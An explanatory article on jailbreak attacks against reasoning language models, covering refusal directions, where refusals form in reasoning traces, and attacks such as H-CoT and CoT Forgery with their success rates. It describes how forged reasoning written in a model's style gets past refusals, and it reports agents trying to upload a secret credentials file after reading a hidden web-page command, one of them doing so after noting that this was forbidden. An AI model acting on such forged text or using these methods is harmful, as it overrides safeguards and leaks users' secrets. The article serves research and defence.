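# Jailbreak attacks that exploit the extended reasoning of language models

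## What is a reasoning model, and what counts as jailbreaking one?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps are called its reasoning trace, and the user may see all of it, a summary, or nothing. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the approach widely known, and it has since become the normal way to build a large model. OpenAI removed outdated guidance for "pre-reasoning models" from its published rules for model behaviour in August 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

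Developers also train models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon or breaking into someone's computer. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that gets a model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. Many reasoning models decide in the trace whether to refuse a request. This can make refusals more accurate, because the model can unpick a disguised request before answering it. It also puts the decision into text, which an attacker can sometimes imitate, steer or write directly.

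### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything that stands before it; the software picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, write this as follows, where x is the request and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the output:

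p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The formula has no term for who wrote the earlier tokens. If someone else supplied y₁ to y₁₀, the probabilities for y₁₁ are the same as if the model had generated those ten tokens itself. The model also has no memory to check the tokens against. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) point out that a conversation with a language model is a kind of illusion, because the software resubmits all the earlier messages with every new request. The model's "previous output" is therefore whatever text arrives under that label.

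*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports no obvious structural difference between reasoning models and earlier chat models, leaving aside experimental systems that reason in internal activations instead of text. The two differ in their training. Older chat models would often reason step by step if a user asked them to, but reasoning models are trained to do so unasked. Developers train them on long worked solutions, or use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that reach a correct result, which a simple program can often check in mathematics or programming.

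The output of such a model has two parts, and the probability of the whole splits accordingly:

p(trace, answer | request) = p(trace | request) × p(answer | request, trace)

The first factor is how likely the model is to produce a particular reasoning trace after reading the request. The second is how likely it is to give a particular answer after producing that trace. Because the answer depends on the trace, anyone can influence the answer by influencing the trace.

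Some invented numbers show how much the refusal rate can depend on the trace's conclusion. Suppose that for a certain harmful request, 99 in 100 traces end in "not allowed". The model refuses 99% of the time after those traces, but only 10% of the time after traces that end in "allowed". The overall refusal rate is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 98%. Without changing the model's parameters, an attacker who rewords the request so that half the traces end in "allowed" lowers the rate to about 55%, and an attacker who can dictate the trace lowers it to 10%.

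The split follows from the product rule of probability, so it holds for any model that writes a trace before an answer, but it doesn't show how strongly the answer depends on the trace. A developer could in principle train a model to refuse a plainly harmful request whatever the trace concludes, raising the 10% in the example to 95%. An attacker would then gain very little by dictating the trace. Experiments are needed to show how close real models come to this.

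### Roles and the tags that mark them

Everything a model reads and writes forms a single stream of tokens. To give it structure, developers divide the stream into roles and mark each one with tags, which are special tokens at the beginning and end of a passage. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, list five:

- system: standing instructions from the company that runs the model or the application
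- user: what the person in the conversation types
- tool: material from outside, such as a web page or the result of a program
- reasoning: the model's own trace
- assistant: the model's reply to the user

A message's role also determines how much authority it has. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command, from highest to lowest: fixed rules in the document itself, system messages, instructions from an application's developer, instructions from the user, and defaults that context can override. Assistant messages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version has an updated chain of command.

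OpenAI gives the model's own earlier messages no authority, while Ye and colleagues describe the reasoning tag as a sign that the text inside is the model's own thinking, to be trusted and acted on. These seemingly conflicting positions are compatible if we distinguish instructions from premises. Text in a trace has no authority as an instruction, but the model builds its answer on it, so a false premise ("this request is permitted") can achieve what a forbidden instruction could not. In principle, the 2025 document covers this case by saying that lower-ranking content, including the model's own previous messages, should not change how the model interprets higher-ranking principles. Attacks on the trace try to cause such a change.

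Tags mark who wrote each passage, but Ye and colleagues argue that models infer the writer largely from style, a failure they call role confusion.

Tags also mark where the trace ends and the answer begins. Chen and colleagues consider this transition a separate weak spot. A safety check in the trace protects the answer only if the model carries it out before answering, and an input that makes the reasoning look finished can cause the model to skip the check.

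### How models learn to refuse

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older and still common method, people compare or grade a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. A variant called Constitutional AI has a model do much of the grading, guided by written principles. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), both methods use the safety rules only to produce training labels, so the model has to infer the rules from many examples without ever seeing them.

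OpenAI's alternative teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The company starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant safety policy in the system message, has a model respond to a range of prompts, and keeps the responses that score well with a second model, which grades them with access to the policy. It then deletes the policy from the system message and trains the model on the prompts, the reasoning traces that cite the policy, and the answers. This teaches the model to recall the policy when it isn't in the prompt. OpenAI follows this with a round of reinforcement learning, in which the grading model again has access to the policy.

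OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The user asks for advice on payments that the police cannot trace and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning trace, o1 decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, reviews the relevant policy and refuses. In OpenAI's tests, o1 refused more jailbreak prompts and fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The developer ran these tests itself in 2024 and compared o1 with models that answered directly, so the results are better evidence that the method helps than that it withstands attackers who know about it.

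This kind of training makes much of a model's safety depend on the first factor in the two-stage formula. Refusals become well-reasoned, but also dependent on that reasoning. According to Chen and colleagues, the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained this way and released for anyone to download, refuse nearly all direct harmful requests. This does not show that they can resist attacks. In a survey of 116 jailbreak attacks, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) insist on measuring a model's safety on plain harmful prompts separately from its robustness against attacks, because a high score on one does not imply a high score on the other.

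### Jailbreak or prompt injection?

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and the two do overlap. Brůna and colleagues follow the programmer Simon Willison, who defines prompt injection as mixing untrusted text into a trusted prompt so that the model takes the untrusted text as instructions. A jailbreak, on this view, subverts the model's safety training. The terms therefore differ in whether they describe where instructions come from or what the model ends up doing.

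Suppose an assistant compares hotels for a user. If hidden text on a booking page makes it recommend the most expensive one, that is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because the model was not supposed to refuse to recommend hotels. If the user talks the assistant into explaining how to make a nerve agent, that is a jailbreak without an injection. If the hidden text gets the assistant to write malicious software, it is both. Mia and colleagues make the same distinction, counting an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy.

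Definitions of prompt injection vary. Ye and colleagues define it as any case in which low-ranking text takes on the authority of a higher-ranking role, including when a user message imitates a system message or the model's own reasoning. Under their definition, many jailbreaks typed into an ordinary chat window are also injections. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it matters when comparing figures because the same attack can be classified as a jailbreak in one paper and an injection in another.

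### What the attacker controls

An attack that needs the model's parameters doesn't threaten a company that keeps them on its own servers, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless you know what access the attacker had. Four kinds of access cover nearly all the research.

Most attackers can only send chat messages, read the replies, and try again. Researchers call this the black-box setting because the attackers can't see the model's internals.

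Some attackers control a document that the model will read, such as a web page, an email, a file, or a record in an AI agent's memory. They usually cannot choose the user's question or see the response, so in that respect they have less control than a chat user. But while someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets text, someone who plants instructions in a web page may get another person's agent to send out that person's passwords.

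A third group of attackers can write part of the model's output through a programming interface, which developers use to access the model. Some interfaces accept a prefill, which is text that the developer places at the start of the output and the model continues as if it had written it. Prefills have legitimate uses, such as forcing a reply into a certain format. Some interfaces also accept an edited reasoning trace. Brůna and colleagues still class such an attacker as black-box, since an ordinary customer with an account and some knowledge of the message format can carry out the attack. Whether these attacks are possible depends on the software around the model, which varies by provider.

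Finally, an attacker may hold the model's weights (its parameters). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. The attacker can then write any part of the stream, including the trace and tags. They can also compute which small changes to an input would make a given output more likely, and use this to search automatically for strings that jailbreak the model. Chen and colleagues stress that the developer cannot patch copies already downloaded and that nobody monitors their use. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, so a clever prompt is less useful to them than to a chat user, although it costs almost nothing.

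### Attack success rate and the standard test sets

Researchers report results as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, for which a judge decides the attack worked. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a smaller classifier trained for the job.

An attack's success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted by request or by attempt. If an attacker tries each of 100 requests five times, and 60 requests succeed exactly once while the other 40 never do, the success rate is 60% by request and 12% by attempt. Papers also define success differently. Brůna and colleagues sort responses into hits, partial hits and misses, and count only the hits. Chen and colleagues calculate the rate in four ways, from a search for refusal phrases to a threshold on a harmfulness score, and report the average. Long or hidden reasoning makes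 measurement harder still. It also helps to know how often the model complies with the same requests without an attack, because an attack that reaches 30% has achieved little if the model already complies with 25%.

Most of the experiments draw their requests from a few public collections. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, has about 500 harmful instructions, each paired with the opening words of a compliant reply. *HarmBench* (2024) has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve images, and a fixed procedure for running and scoring attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that HarmBench's classifier agrees with human judgments about as well as GPT-4 does. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues (2024), has 313 harmful requests and an evaluator that scores how specific and useful a harmful response is, from 0 to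 1. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues (2024), has 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and a public archive of attack prompts.

### The families of attack

Chen and colleagues sort earlier attacks on safety reasoning into those that mask the intent of a request, those that overload the reasoning, and those that skip it. They argue that masking and overloading attacks counted as successful may produce little useful content, because the disguise often weakens the request or the model never works out what the request was. This criticism is fair, although they are also promoting their own methods.

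The table below divides the attacks more finely, by the part of the process each one exploits. An overthinking attack is an input that makes a model reason far more than its task needs. It doesn't elicit harmful help, so it isn't strictly a jailbreak, but it belongs here because it acts on the same reasoning trace.

| Attack family | What it exploits | Access it needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
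| Forged reasoning | The model's weak sense of who wrote a text | Chat message or document | Harmful answer, or a harmful action by an agent |
| Skipping the safety reasoning | The switch from trace to answer | Chat message; weights for versions that search automatically | Answer with no safety check before it |
| Long harmless reasoning | A refusal signal that may weaken as the trace grows | Chat message | Harmful answer |
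| Formal disguise (mathematics, logic, planning) | Recognition of harmful intent in the request | Chat message | Harmful content as the solution to a problem, sometimes diluted |
| Prefill of the answer or the trace | Dependence of each token on the earlier ones | Programming interface that allows it, or weights | Continuation of a reply that has already begun to comply |
| Study of the visible trace | Safety reasoning on display | Chat that shows the trace | Clues for the next attempt |
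| Overthinking attack | The length of the trace | Chat message or document | Cost and delay for the victim |
| Changes to the model's internals | The activations or parameters behind refusal | Weights | A model that refuses little or nothing |

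## Where in its reasoning does a model decide to refuse?

A model that answers directly must decide whether to refuse by the first few words of its reply. A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before its reply, so it could decide while reading the request, while writing its reasoning trace, or when moving from the trace to the answer. Researchers have two main ways to find out which. They can fix part of the text, have the model complete it many times, and measure how much the outcome still varies. They can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token.

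### The refusal direction

At each layer of the network, a model holds a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them. We can treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked whether refusing corresponds to movement along a single line in this space. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations at the formatting tokens just before the reply. They then averaged each group and subtracted:

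μ = (1/n) × [x(h₁) + … + x(hₙ)]

ν = (1/m) × [x(s₁) + … + x(sₘ)]

r = μ − ν

Here x(h₁) is the activation for the first harmful request, x(s₁) is the activation for the first harmless one, and r is the refusal direction. Each pair of layer and token position gives a candidate for r, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests.

To remove the direction, they scaled r to length 1, which gives r̂, and subtracted from every activation x the part that lies along it:

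x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The term r̂ᵀx measures how far x points along the refusal direction. As an invented two-dimensional example, let μ = (4, 5) and ν = (1, 1). Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 5) has a component of 7 along r̂, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂.

Subtracting the averages shows only that the model represents harmful and harmless requests differently, possibly just because their topics differ. The interventions test whether this difference affects behaviour. In 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing r made the models comply with many harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With r added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous".

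The text of the prompt still affected whether these models refused. With the refusal direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its default system prompt and 22.6% with it.

Later work suggests that models have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. It finds a distinct direction for each category, although steering along any of them has much the same effect. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that one direction is enough to control safety refusals, but that several different directions work about equally well.

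### How much does the trace settle?

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studies these questions in four open-weight reasoning models. Three of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, learned to reason by distillation, which means imitating the outputs of a larger model. OpenAI trained the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, to reason about safety rules.

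The first experiment used 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. For each one, a model wrote five traces, and then five answers from each trace. The StrongREJECT evaluator scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the trace determines whether the model refuses, answers to the same request should vary between traces and agree within each one, whereas the trace should make no difference if the request alone determines it.

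| Model | Mean score | Spread given the request | Spread given request and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores, averaged over requests. It falls in every model once the trace is fixed, but part of the fall is an artefact of small groups. Suppose 1 answer in 25 complies and the trace has no influence. The standard deviation of all 25 answers is about 0.20, but the average standard deviation within the groups of five is 0.08. So the halving in the two DeepSeek models is weaker evidence than it looks. The fifteenfold fall in gpt-oss-20b is too large to explain this way.

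For one request about identity theft, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote three reasoning traces that led to refusal in all ten reruns of each, and two that led to full compliance in all ten. The model computed the same activations from the request each time, so the difference must have come from the reasoning it wrote afterward.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in the trace where the outcome is determined. They chose 32 requests per model for which the trace clearly mattered, cut each trace after every sentence in turn, and let the model finish ten times from each cut. The outcome was often fixed after a single sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but settled gradually over the whole trace in gpt-oss-20b.

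Small differences in the wording of the opening sentence could determine the outcome. Two openings restated the same request in nearly the same words, yet over 15 completions one gave an average score of 0.98 and the other 0.00. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same two sentences gave 1.00 and 0.13. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned this behavior from their common teacher, DeepSeek-R1, though the researchers did not test DeepSeek-R1. They also suspect that distillation teaches a model to produce text that looks like deliberation but only partly works as deliberation. That would explain the contrast with gpt-oss-20b, but the models also differ in size, and the 32 requests cannot show how often the trace matters in general.

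### Removing the direction from a reasoning model

For the last experiment, the same researchers computed refusal directions for the four models. They contrasted cases the model consistently refused with cases where it consistently complied, which ties the direction more closely to refusal itself than contrasting harmful with harmless requests does. They computed one version from activations at the end of the request and another from activations in the trace. The two versions pointed in rather different directions, which suggests that refusal in these models has more than one component.

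On 24 requests that all four models normally refuse, removing the trace version raised the average score to between 0.50 and 0.89, depending on the model. Removing the end-of-request version gave averages between 0.29 and 0.82. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the method is less reliable than in chat models that answer directly, in that it often fails on the requests that models refuse most firmly. Across all 487 held-out requests, however, removing the trace version cut gpt-oss-20b's refusal rate from 93% to 3.5%.

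The intervention also lowered most scores on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning by 5% to 30% in relative terms. With the end-of-request version, about 40% of gpt-oss-20b's traces never finished. Arditi and colleagues had found little effect on other abilities in chat models.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the contribution of the trace from that of the activations. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused and pushed its activations away from refusal, under different conditions:

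- With the original trace left in place, the model complied with 39% of the requests.
- With the trace deleted, it complied with 70%.
- When it wrote a new trace during the intervention, it complied with 94%.
- When the researchers kept that new trace but stopped the intervention, it complied with 48%.

The original trace evidently preserved many refusals when the model's internals were altered directly, and the new trace could overturn nearly half of them without any such alteration. These results come from one small model, and removing the trace puts a reasoning model in an unusual situation, which may account for some of the jump to 70%. The last condition avoids that problem and is the most relevant to attackers who can only supply text.

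### Is the outcome settled before the trace begins?

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) provides the main evidence that the trace does not play a large role in the decision. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict from the first token of the trace whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one request that the model refused and one that it complied with, the probe correctly ranked the first as more likely to be refused 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. A classifier that saw only the token itself did little better than chance, so the probe's prediction depends on what the model has computed from the request.

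Letting the model reason changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of requests. Once the first fifth of the reasoning trace was fixed, the outcome rarely changed. The model's reasoning sometimes switched between supporting refusal and supporting compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no detectable effect on the answer. Most of the switches happened when the outcome was already nearly certain.

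These results conflict less with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues than they seem. The probe compares different requests, and many outcomes are easy to predict because a model will refuse some requests and answer others whatever it writes in its trace. The table above implies the same thing, since the spread for gpt-oss-20b is only 0.045 even before the trace is fixed. The resampling experiments examine the remaining requests, which the same model may either refuse or answer. Also, if an outcome is settled after a fifth of the trace, the text in that fifth may have settled it. Jailbreaks plausibly work by making predictable outcomes uncertain, so the trace could matter more under attack than in ordinary use.

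The text of the trace is still a poor guide to what the model will do. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) found that a probe on activations during the trace predicted unsafe answers better than GPT-4.1 or humans reading the text. In some cases, the model called a request illegal in its trace and then answered it anyway. Outside safety, *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing models' activations flipped their decisions about whether to use a tool, and the models often justified the new decision in their traces instead of resisting it.

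A refusal can also fail at the very end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a probe's estimate of refusal through the whole trace. In poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed high for most of the trace and then collapsed over the last few tokens. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so its high readings may partly reflect the harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse. But disabling the 3% of attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) that most suppressed refusal also reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

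### Attention to harmful words

When a model generates a token, its attention heads give each earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, asked whether these weights differ between jailbreaks that work and jailbreaks that fail. They averaged the weights over all layers, heads and answer tokens, and computed the share that went to harmful words:

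attention share = attention to harmful words ÷ attention to all words

The share was measured separately for the request and the trace in 100 jailbreak attempts on Qwen3-8B, of which 42 succeeded. Successful attempts tended to have a low share in the request and a high share in the trace. One failed attempt had 4.3% in the request and 0.7% in the trace, while one successful attempt had 2.7% and 6.8%. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

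This correlation could mean that the model doesn't refuse because it overlooks the harmful words in the request, but there are also more ordinary explanations. The attention weights come from the tokens of the answer, which the model writes after it has finished reasoning. An answer that explains how to commit a crime will draw on the parts of the trace that discuss the crime, so high attention there may result from compliance. Lin and colleagues give much the same explanation for this half of the pattern. A long, elaborate jailbreak prompt also contains more harmless words, which lowers the share of attention on harmful ones even if attention has nothing to do with why the prompt works.

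Their second experiment is somewhat stronger. They trained an automated system to rewrite jailbreak prompts and rewarded it for producing the attention pattern associated with successful attacks. Its attack success rate on Qwen3-8B was 96%, compared with 88% when the reward was a judge's harmfulness score and 82% when it was only success or failure. The pattern is therefore useful to an attacker who can see a model's attention. But the experiment doesn't show that the attention causes the success, because each rewrite also changes the prompt in many other ways. Showing that would require changing the attention weights while keeping the text the same, which is closer to what Yin and colleagues did with attention heads at the end of the trace.

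### What a drawn-out decision means for an attacker

A decision that forms over many tokens gives an attacker more places to interfere. If the first sentence of the trace can settle the outcome, an attacker can pre-empt the decision by supplying or steering that sentence. An attacker can also give the model something else to reason about at the point where it would normally consider whether to help. Or the harmful words may receive too little attention because they are surrounded by so much harmless text. Refusal dilution, the proposed weakening of the refusal signal as harmless reasoning accumulates, is a version of this last idea.

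A long reasoning trace also gives the model time to recover. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model kept 61 of 100 refusals when it had its original trace, even while the researchers pushed its activations towards compliance. Models seem to recover much less often by changing their minds partway through. Ri and colleagues counted only 0.09 to 0.19 swings per trace that measurably changed the chance of refusal, and those include swings towards compliance. But the swings that had an effect moved the answer in the direction the text argued for in 87% to 98% of cases, so a model that talks itself back into refusing halfway through can still end up refusing.

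## Can forged reasoning in a prompt pass for the model's own?

An attacker in an ordinary chat window cannot write inside the model's reasoning tags, but can type forged reasoning, text that looks like a reasoning trace, into the user message. A model that relied on the tags to identify its own reasoning would give this text no more weight than any other claim from a user. Yang and colleagues' experiment does not show whether real models treat it this way, because the trace that kept their model complying was in the model's own reasoning section. Two attacks, H-CoT and CoT Forgery, test this by putting the forged reasoning in the user message.

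### Imitating the work instead of the safety check

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *H-CoT*, divided the reasoning trace into two phases. In the justification phase, the model considers whether its safety policy allows the request. In the execution phase, it works out the answer. If J stands for a passage of justification and E for a passage of execution, the process looks like this:

request → J₁ → J₂ → … → E₁ → E₂ → … → answer

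Real traces can switch back and forth between the phases. If the justification ends in a refusal, there is usually no execution phase.

The researchers first tried forging the justification by adding text to the prompt that said the request complied with policy, written in the style of the thoughts that OpenAI's o1 displays to users. The model still did its own safety reasoning and refused, even when the prompt also contained forged execution text.

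Kuo and colleagues then dropped the justification and forged only the execution phase. The inserted text reads like notes from a model already partway through the task and doesn't raise the question of permission. This usually worked. They argue that developers train reasoning models mainly to solve hard problems, so a model given work already under way tends to continue it and skip the safety check. Forged permission has the opposite effect because it brings up the safety policy, which o1 knew well.

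They also describe the difference in terms of information theory. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty, and mutual information, I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In their account, the model picks execution text that reduces its uncertainty about the solution, and justification text that matches the safety policy as closely as possible:

execution: minimise H(E | x)

justification: maximise I([x, J]; policy)

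A forged justification supposedly lowers the mutual information so sharply that the model writes a new justification to compensate and refuses the request. Forged execution text supposedly gives the model a whole series of steps to check instead of a single statement.

Kuo and colleagues call this an analogy and say that it isn't a formal proof. They did not measure either quantity, and the mathematics fails if we take it literally. The chain rule for mutual information gives

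I([x, J]; policy) = I(x; policy) + I(J; policy | x)

The last term is never negative, so adding a justification cannot lower the total. It is still reasonable to think that a model can check one false sentence against a rule more easily than it can judge a long piece of half-finished work.

The contrast between the phases did not appear in DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The researchers gave these models complete traces, including the justification, and the attack still worked. But these were genuine traces from attempts in which the model had complied, so the justifications already favoured answering. The test on o1 was different because it used a permission that o1 had not written.

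### The Malicious-Educator results

To measure the attack, Kuo and colleagues wrote Malicious-Educator, a set of 50 requests on ten subjects, including terrorism, drug crime and human trafficking. In each request, the user claims to be an instructor who needs a detailed criminal plan for teaching. The researchers chose requests so severe that o1 would refuse them despite this excuse.

The researchers sent each request ten times to o1 and o3-mini and five times to the other models, and counted each attempt as a separate success or failure. Replies that only explained how to prevent the crime counted as failures. A ChatGPT model also rated the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 5, and every failure scored 0.

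| Model | Success, plain request | Success with H-CoT | Mean harm rating, plain request | Mean harm rating with H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% | 0.04 | 4.30 |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% | 0.04 | 4.57 |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% | 0.40 | 4.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 96.8% | 3.77 | 4.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | 100% | 4.28 | 4.71 |

The ratings help separate real successes from nominal ones. SelfCipher, an older attack that disguises the request, succeeded in 32% of attempts on o1, but its mean rating was only 0.50. Failures scored 0, so its successful replies averaged about 0.50 ÷ 0.32, or 1.6. The same calculation for H-CoT gives 4.5, so its successful replies were far more harmful on average.

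The starting rates on OpenAI's models are low partly because the researchers used o1's refusals to select the requests. This doesn't explain the high rates under attack. We can learn little about H-CoT from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, since both complied with most of the requests without it. The forged text also transferred between models. The researchers based it on o1's displayed thoughts and reused it on o1-pro and o3-mini, although the version of o3-mini they tested did not show its reasoning.

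OpenAI's o1 also changed during the study. It refused fewer of the plain requests in February 2025 than in January, and its refusals also varied with the user's apparent location. Kuo and colleagues suspect that OpenAI sacrificed some safety to compete with DeepSeek-R1, but their only evidence is the timing.

The experiment has no control for style. Forged execution text sounds like a trace, but it also describes how to approach the task. A model could copy this description as an example, or follow it as an instruction, without mistaking it for its own reasoning. Gemini showed some signs of copying. When the researchers inserted a trace from a reply that began with "certainly", all five new replies began the same way.

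### CoT Forgery

Ye and colleagues designed a second attack to isolate the effect of apparent authorship. In CoT Forgery, another language model imitates the target's style to write a fake trace that cites an invented policy and concludes that the request is allowed. The attacker sends the request and the trace in a single user message, and doesn't revise them if the target refuses.

The researchers tried this on six OpenAI models with the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. Without the forgery, the models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests. With it, the attack succeeded on more than 80% of requests to gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and on 17% to 52% of requests to three sizes of GPT-5, which OpenAI had given further safety mechanisms. The attack also worked on models from other developers, succeeding 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on Minimax-M2. Gemini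 2.5 Pro judged the replies, and counted an attack as successful only if the reply gave the requested information. It had also written the forgeries, but Ye and colleagues report similar success rates when a different model did both.

The researchers then put the forged reasoning in a web page instead of the user's message. An agent with command-line access had to summarise a Wikipedia article, and its working folder contained a file of secret credentials. The page contained a hidden command, worded as if it came from the user, to upload the file to an outside server. Across 100 pages, the command alone worked 0% to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding a paragraph of forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

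These figures count attempts to upload the file, whether or not it reached the server. In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, then tried to upload the file.

CoT Forgery uses a forged justification, the kind of text that failed on o1. The two teams tested different models, so o1 may have been better at resisting such forgeries. The style of the forgeries may also matter. o1 shows users a summary of its reasoning under short headings, and Kuo and colleagues imitated that summary. Ye and colleagues imitated raw traces, which are clipped and repetitive. If a model recognises its own reasoning by style, imitating the summary should work less well than imitating the raw traces. But the execution text that worked on o1 was also in the summary style, so part of H-CoT's success may come from the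 content of that text rather than from impersonation.

### Does the argument matter, or only the style?

Ye and colleagues replaced the invented policies in the forged trace with absurd ones, such as a rule that a request is acceptable because the user has a lucky coin. The attack succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications. This suggests that the model did not treat the trace as an argument from the user, since a ridiculous argument should have failed.

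In the next experiment, the language model that had written the forgeries rewrote them in ordinary prose, with instructions to preserve the content. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop on every model. In the original style, absurd policies did almost as well as plausible ones, so the models don't seem to have checked the content there. That makes it less likely that the rewrites failed because clear prose made a false policy easier to notice.

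The researchers also changed one feature of the text at a time on gpt-oss-20b. Turning the clipped fragments into standard sentences lowered the success rate from 61% to 26%. Replacing a single common two-word phrase lowered it to 42%, while changing the pronouns made little difference. The 61% starting figure is puzzling because the same model exceeded 80% in the main test, so the relative sizes of the drops are more informative than the exact levels. The drops still suggest that the attack depends on quite superficial features of the text.

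### Reading the role from the activations

These experiments show that style changes what a model does. To find out whether it also changes how the model represents the source of the text, Ye and colleagues trained role probes. Given the activation for one token, a role probe estimates which role the token belongs to:

P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) ÷ Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Here h is the activation, w_r and b_r are numbers that the probe learns for role r, and the sum runs over all the roles. The researchers call the probability for the reasoning role "CoTness".

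The researchers trained the probe on neutral passages from the web, wrapping each one in every role's tags in turn. The words were the same in each version, so the probe could only learn how the tags change the activations. In ordinary conversations, the text inside reasoning tags also sounds like reasoning, so the probe could have learned to detect that style instead of the tags.

They then applied the probe for gpt-oss-20b to a conversation about growing tomatoes, under three conditions:

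| Tags around the conversation | Average CoTness of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Everything inside user tags | 85% |

With the correct tags, the user's questions scored only 3% as reasoning and the model's replies 5%, so the probe could clearly tell the roles apart. When the whole conversation was inside user tags, the probe gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text. Although the probe had learned only about tags, it was responding to style, and the real tag made almost no difference. This suggests that the model represents text tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning in much the same way.

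The tomato example is a single conversation, but a larger test gave similar results for other roles. Across 200 conversations and four open-weight models, the researchers put users' messages inside tool tags, as if they had come from a web page. The probes still gave the messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. An agent faces the same situation when a web page contains a command that sounds like its user.

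In the StrongREJECT attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the forged traces had an average CoTness of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. The versions rewritten in ordinary prose averaged 29%. Across all 626 attempts, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. But these attempts include both the original and rewritten forgeries, so much of the trend may just repeat the finding that rewriting lowers both CoTness and success.

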